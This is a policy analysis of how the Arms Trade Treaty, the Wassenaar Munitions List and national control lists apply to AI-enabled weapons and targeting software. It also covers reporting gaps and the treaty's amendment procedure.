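Many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a data set. Officials can classify a data set made for one weapon more easily than one bought off the shelf. But some national authorities interpret "specially designed" more strictly than others, so a company may need a licence for the same model in one country but not in another.

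### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a company trains a drone's AI model to recognize armoured vehicles in infrared video. The company's government is a party to the treaty and applies the Wassenaar list. The drone is a fixed-wing aircraft armed with guided missiles, so the treaty covers it as a combat aircraft.

| What the company exports | Does the treaty apply? | Does the munitions list require a licence? |
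|---|---|---|
| An armed drone with the model installed | Yes, to the drone as a whole | Yes, for the drone and its software |
| A separate module made for that drone | Only on the broad reading of Article 4 | Yes, because the software is specially designed for a listed item |
| An online update for drones already delivered | Probably not | Yes, if national law treats the update as an export |
| A general vision model that the buyer later adapts | No | Usually not, though a catch-all control may apply |
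| Software that recommends targets to military staff | No, unless it is part of a listed weapon | Probably, if it is specially designed for military use |

The separate module contains the same model as the complete drone and could contribute to the same violations. The munitions list requires a licence for both, but on the better reading of Article 4, the treaty requires an Article 7 risk assessment only for the complete drone. The government may choose to assess the module in the same way.

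The general vision model is difficult for both regimes. If the company adapts the model for the drone before export, the result is specially modified software and needs a licence. If the buyer adapts it at home, no export takes place when the civilian model becomes a military one. The company could still need a licence if its engineers help, because ML22 covers technical assistance. A buyer who downloads an openly published model and adapts it alone needs nothing further from the company.

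Software that recommends targets can influence many attacks without being part of any weapon. Bromley and Maletta note that the Israeli military has reportedly used a system called Lavender to help make targeting decisions in Gaza. A company could sell such a system to run on ordinary office computers, and officers could pass the results to pilots or artillery crews. Article 4 would not apply, because the software is not a component of the aircraft or the guns. At least on the broad reading, Article 4 could apply if the software came as part of a warship's combat system. The munitions list covers this kind of software more directly, since ML21 includes software specially designed for military command, control and intelligence.

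The treaty can still address targeting software indirectly. When a party assesses an export of bombs or combat aircraft, it can consider how the buyer chooses targets, including any software the buyer uses. If that software has a record of poor target recommendations, this would count against the weapons sale, but it would not prevent another company from selling the buyer targeting software.

### Should the treaty cover dual-use AI?

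In March 2026 some delegations told the implementation working group that dual-use technologies were becoming more important, civilian and military applications were harder to separate, and AI posed challenges. Others warned against focusing too much on new technology, because small arms and parts remain the priority for many states. The group's chair, Colonel Philippe Lejeune of France, acknowledged the interest in dual-use technologies but reminded delegations that the treaty "applies to conventional arms", according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation.

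Lejeune is right that a general-purpose AI model is not a conventional arm. But Article 4 does not exclude parts with civilian uses, so that point does not justify leaving a commercial component out of a drone kit's assessment. The point is also the chair's own conclusion, not a binding interpretation by the parties.

There are good reasons to keep most dual-use AI outside the treaty. A rule that covered every model with a possible military use would cover much of the software industry. Brockmann warns that controls on all widely applicable data and models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. The treaty's preamble states that arms regulation should not hamper legitimate trade in technology for peaceful purposes. Facial recognition has both military and civilian uses. According to Bromley and Maletta, the Israeli military has reportedly used Corsight AI's technology to identify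 people in Gaza, and banks and shops also use the company's systems.

An export licence can also do little to keep a model from a particular army once the developer has released it for anyone to download. Enforcement is weak even for private sales, because customs officers cannot inspect a download. Authorities may need specialized audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and poorer states may lack the staff for this work. Some companies and researchers do not realize that they are exporters.

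Supporters of controls can reply that governments can control military software without licensing all AI. Rules can be limited to software specially designed for a weapon, and to unlisted software when the exporter knows of a specified military use. Brockmann suggests that governments state which end uses should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and publish guidance on what counts as "specially designed" or "required". They could also extend military end-use controls beyond embargoed countries to other high-risk destinations and buyers.

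This reply largely answers the worry that controls would be too broad, since a photo-sorting model sold to a shop would not need a licence unless someone modified it to guide a missile. It helps somewhat with enforcement, because arms manufacturers and their suppliers are easier to identify and audit than every software company. It does little about open publication, because a buyer can still adapt a public model without the developer's knowledge. The developer's government would then have no transaction to stop under either a design test or an end-use test.

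## Can national control lists or a change to the treaty close the gaps?

A government can close most of the gaps for its own exporters by adopting a broad national control list, as many exporting states have done, but it cannot make other parties to the treaty do the same. An amendment would be needed to require parties to control items clearly outside the treaty's text, and it would bind only the parties that accepted it.

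### What must a national list contain?

Article 5(2) of the treaty says each party "shall establish and maintain" a control system that includes a national control list. Article 5(4) requires the party to send its list to the treaty's secretariat, which makes it available to the other parties. The list must cover at least the minimum definitions and the ammunition and parts in Articles 3 and 4. Article 5(3) encourages parties to cover more but doesn't require it.

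Control Arms (2018) told the implementation working group that a national control list covering only the minimum would be "considerably narrower and less detailed" than the lists of states with well-developed controls.

Governments that want a wider control list usually copy an existing one. The Wassenaar Munitions List has 22 main entries, and the WTO notes that discussions of the "broadest range" of arms often refer to it. The European Union's Common Military List is very similar. Both cover uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels designed for military use, whatever their weight, as well as military software and technology. A party that adopts either list therefore controls the small explosive boats, unarmoured robots and separate targeting modules that the treaty probably does not cover. Smaller states can also use a model list that New Zealand drew up for Pacific islands and, according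 to Holtom, presented to the working group.

Some governments avoid repeated redrafting by writing a law that refers to the current version of a multilateral list, according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP11* (2025). When the list changes, national law changes with it. This is quick, but a country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement then accepts controls it had no part in negotiating.

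### Does the treaty apply to the extra items?

Putting an item on a national list does not necessarily bring it under the treaty. Articles 6 and 7 apply only to the weapons, ammunition and parts that the treaty covers, and software that recommends targets to military staff is usually none of these. A state party that lists such software may apply the treaty's risk assessment to it, but the treaty does not require this.

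The answer is less clear when a party widens one of the eight categories, for example by defining "warships" to include armed boats of five tonnes. Article 5(3) sets a minimum for "national definitions", so one could argue that each party's own definition determines what the treaty covers for that party. If so, a government that approved a sale knowing that the buyer would use the boats to attack civilians would breach Article 6 as well as any national rule.

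The extra boats are better seen as a voluntary addition. Article 5(3) encourages parties to apply the treaty more broadly, and governments would hesitate to add items if every addition created a new international duty. The disagreement matters less than it seems because a party can always narrow its definition back to the minimum without breaching the treaty.

Other law can still bind the exporter. EU members must apply a common position on arms exports. It contains eight criteria and uses "clear risk" as the threshold for refusal, as an EU official explained to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation in March 2026. An EU government may therefore have to refuse an export of targeting software that the treaty does not cover.

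### How many parties have a complete list?

The best evidence on national control lists comes from the initial reports in which parties describe their control systems. Holtom found that 53 of the 63 parties whose reports were public in February 2021 had a control list. Of these lists, 51 covered all eight categories, 53 covered ammunition and 52 covered parts and components. The Stimson Center's *Taking Stock of ATT Initial Reports* (2022) examined 64 reports that were public at the end of 2021 and found slightly lower figures, with 51 parties having a list and 51 controlling parts. The difference may come from how the two studies treated blank or unclear answers.

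More recently, Kirkham told the working group that 53 parties had reported controlling parts and components as of 2025, most of them members of the EU, the Wassenaar Arrangement or both. Control Arms (2026) restated this as "only 53 States Parties currently do so", which the evidence does not support, because many parties have reported nothing or have kept their reports private. In *Status of Reporting*, Nijs (2026) counts initial reports from 94 of the 118 parties, and 23 of those reports are not public. If the figure of 53 rests on public reports, as the earlier counts did, it is about three-quarters of the parties whose reports are public.

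The public reports probably give too favourable a picture of the whole membership. In the Stimson Center's count, 5% of reporting parties in Europe kept their reports private, compared with 57% in Africa and 63% in Asia, so Europe, where wide lists are common, is overrepresented. The answers are also unverified and often old. The secretariat had received only eight updates to initial reports by August 2026.

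Many parties nevertheless use wide control lists. Holtom estimated in 2021 that at least 38 used the EU or Wassenaar list as a key reference. These were the 27 EU members and 11 other parties that belong to Wassenaar.

### Countries still building their lists

El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo were each still creating a consolidated control list when they reported to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation in March 2026. The steps they mentioned included a technical committee from several institutions, national workshops, a roadmap, training for border officials and a legal instrument that is easy to update. They had difficulty matching their existing national categories to the treaty's eight, which requires people who know how to classify weapons.

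Such work can take years. El Salvador was already among the ten parties that Holtom identified in 2021 as reporting no control list.

The three countries pointed out that a state without a consolidated list may still regulate arms through its laws on firearms, ammunition, explosives and terrorism. Such laws can cover rifles and grenades, but a firearms law is unlikely to mention uncrewed weapons or software. Saferworld, an organization that helps governments implement the treaty, told the same meeting that existing laws focus mainly on small arms. It added that some governments see themselves only as importers and overlook transit, brokering and new domestic production. It advised adopting an established international list.

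That advice suits autonomous weapons well, because a country that starts to assemble drones or write targeting software may become an exporter before its officials have written their own definitions.

### The same robot from two countries

Suppose a company makes an unarmoured military robot that carries a 7.62 mm machine gun. It also sells software that detects people and aims the gun. The company has factories in two countries that are parties to the treaty. Country A has adopted the full Wassenaar Munitions List, while Country B controls only what the treaty requires.

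| Export | From Country A | From Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with the gun attached | Licence for the robot and the gun | Licence probably needed for the gun only |
| Robot without a gun | Licence needed | No licence |
| Targeting software, sent by download | Licence needed, if national law treats a download as an export | No licence |
| Lessons in retraining the software for new targets | Licence probably needed, as technical assistance | No licence |

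Suppose the buyer's army has repeatedly fired on civilians and already owns suitable machine guns. Country A can refuse both the robot and the software. The treaty does not require it to refuse, but its own law may. Country B's officials may never hear of the sale, or may have no legal power to stop it if they do, but Country B has still complied with the treaty.

The company could try to avoid Country A's controls by moving the work to Country B. If it sends finished software there from Country A, that transfer is an export, and Country A can refuse it or attach conditions on resale. If engineers write the software in Country B from the start, Country A has nothing to license. Country A then loses a sale because of its wider list, and the buyer can still get the software.

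Country A's controls can still be useful. Few countries may be able to supply an advanced system, and a refusal can delay the buyer or raise its costs. But the benefit depends on how many capable exporters apply similar rules.

### Licensing without a strict test

A control list copied from the Wassenaar Arrangement determines which exports need a licence, but not when the government must refuse one. The arrangement, unlike the treaty, grew out of a Cold War committee that kept advanced military technology from the Soviet bloc, and it aims for international security and stability, according to GCSP's *Synergies between the Arms Trade Treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement*. A government that wants to prevent abuses with its wider list must add a suitable risk assessment.

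Some parties lack a full risk assessment even for the items the treaty covers. The Stimson Center found that 53 parties reported a licensing system for arms exports, but only 46 said that their risk assessment included all the criteria in Articles 7(1) and 7(4). Belize, El Salvador, Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay and Zambia regulated exports without any assessment criteria.

Wealthy exporters can also weaken a broad control list through the way they license the items on it. Kirkham describes bulk licences in the F-35 fighter programme that allow very large quantities of parts to move over many years. A similar licence for software could cover a long series of updates without anyone in government examining what each one changes.

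### Deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its lists by consensus, so any member can block an addition. Russia vetoed several additions in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. The members still made incremental updates, and a growing number of states, along with the EU, adopted their own controls on the blocked items.

Laws that automatically follow the Wassenaar list include the additions that Russia accepts but miss those that other governments adopt separately. A country that relies on such a law would also need to monitor the rules of the EU and other exporters.

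The deadlock probably matters less for purpose-built weapons than for dual-use AI. The munitions list's "specially designed" test can cover a new targeting program without a new entry. Dual-use controls more often depend on named items and technical thresholds, which go out of date as products improve.

### What could the parties agree without an amendment?

Article 17(4) requires the parties' annual conference to review how the treaty is working, "including developments in the field of conventional arms". The conference must also consider questions of interpretation and adopt recommendations. Holtom argues that this gives the conference, or a body under it, clear authority to review the treaty's scope.

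A shared interpretation would be most useful where the text is ambiguous. The parties could agree that "combat aircraft" includes armed drones, or that software can be a component under Article 4. If all of them accepted such an interpretation, it would carry considerable weight under the general rules of treaty interpretation. They could not interpret the 500-tonne threshold for warships as covering a five-tonne boat, because that would replace the text rather than interpret it.

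The conference could also recommend that parties use the Register's current descriptions as their minimum, which Holtom lists as one way to update the treaty's scope. That would remove any remaining doubt about whether armed drones are covered, but it would not extend coverage to small uncrewed boats, because the Register's latest review left the warship description unchanged.

Voluntary guidance would help some governments. The treaty already has a basic guide to setting up a national control system. In March 2026 many delegations were interested in more guidance on control lists, including practical examples, model lists and standard templates. Others asked for technical guidance for customs officers and closer contact with the World Customs Organization. A model list with entries for uncrewed vessels and military software could help a government that lacks specialists, but it would have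 little effect on one that knowingly leaves the gap open.

### How would an amendment work?

Holtom told the working group in 2025 that any update to the treaty's scope would require an amendment. This is true of the minimum scope that the treaty requires, but parties can apply the treaty more widely without amending it.

Parties have been able to propose amendments under Article 20 since 24 December 2020, six years after the treaty entered into force. After that date, the conference may consider proposals only every three years. The article does not specify which years, but if the cycle runs from the August 2021 conference, the first after that date, the next opportunities are in 2027 and 2030.

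A proposal must then pass several stages:

1. The secretariat circulates it to all parties at least 180 days before the conference.
2. Within 120 days of circulation, a majority of parties must say that they support considering it. With 118 parties, that means 60.
3. The conference tries to reach consensus. If it fails, three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt the amendment.
4. The amendment enters into force 90 days after a majority of the parties have formally accepted it, counting the membership at the time of adoption. It binds only the parties that accept it.

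According to the ATT Secretariat, 91 parties took part in the August 2026 conference. If all 91 had voted on an amendment, 69 votes in favour would have adopted it and 23 against would have blocked it. No single government has a veto, unlike in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Timing is a more immediate obstacle to amending the treaty. The 2027 conference opens on 23 August, so the secretariat would have to circulate a proposal by 24 February, but the working group that discusses scope does not meet until 16 March. Any amendment from its talks would probably have to wait until 2030. The list of documents for the 2026 conference contains no proposal to amend the treaty.

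Holtom suggests two ways to amend the treaty so that it follows the Register. States could amend Article 2(1) each time the Register changes, or delete the words in Article 5(3) that fix the minimum at the treaty's entry into force. The deletion would avoid repeated amendments, but it would tie the treaty to a UN process that includes Russia, the United States and other non-parties. The latest review in that process did not lower the warship threshold below 500 tonnes. A direct amendment on uncrewed vessels or software would do more to close the gaps.

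Even a successful amendment would leave two groups of parties with different duties. A state that exports explosive boats could vote against the amendment, decline to accept it and remain bound by the old text. States that joined after the amendment took effect would normally be bound by the amended text. The difference might therefore shrink over time, although stricter terms could discourage some states from joining.

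### From the 2025 talks to the August 2026 conference

In February 2025, some delegations told the working group that the treaty's fixed scope could not reflect new technology or changing security needs. That May, one delegation suggested periodic review conferences that would not involve amending the treaty. Several others supported the idea or were open to it. The August 2025 conference asked a sub-group of the working group to examine scope and national control lists, including the handling of parts.

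The sub-group began this work in March 2026 and discussed whether to create an informal group of specialists. Supporters wanted it to review publicly available national lists and develop general recommendations. At the preparatory meeting in May, other delegations worried about duplicated effort, the growing workload and less in-depth participation. Some had earlier asked for more detail before deciding whether the group would be useful and within the working group's mandate.

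Both sides have a point. Reviewing national lists is technical work that a large annual meeting cannot do well, and Holtom recommended such a review as early as 2021. Control Arms warned that recommendations for "continued dialogue", without decisions on next steps, would leave the agenda broader and without direction. But small delegations cannot attend every meeting, and the ATT Secretariat reports that unpaid contributions threaten the organization of future meetings.

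The August 2026 conference made no decision and asked the sub-group to continue discussing scope, national lists and the "potential utility" of an informal group, taking existing multilateral lists into account. It did support an informal group to advise the secretariat on reporting tools, and the parties had a written description of how that group would work. Supporters of a group on scope may do better in 2027 if they propose a similarly precise mandate with a limited task and an end date.

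The parties are also preparing a five-year treaty strategy, which the United Kingdom proposed and the 2025 conference endorsed. The 2026 conference took note of draft elements and asked for a full draft that the August 2027 conference could adopt. Control Arms wants the parties to use this process to identify provisions whose interpretation needs clarification. A strategy cannot change the treaty's scope, but it could set a deadline for reviewing national lists and for deciding whether to propose an amendment in time for 2030.

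### Could new rules on autonomous weapons cover transfers?

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

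Rules on autonomous weapons could include limits on transfers. States have long discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which offers a precedent. Its protocol on blinding laser weapons bans transferring them as well as using them. A similar binding ban could cover a small autonomous boat that falls outside the Arms Trade Treaty's categories. It would not cover a remotely piloted boat of the same size, and it might not cover targeting software sold separately unless the drafters included it.
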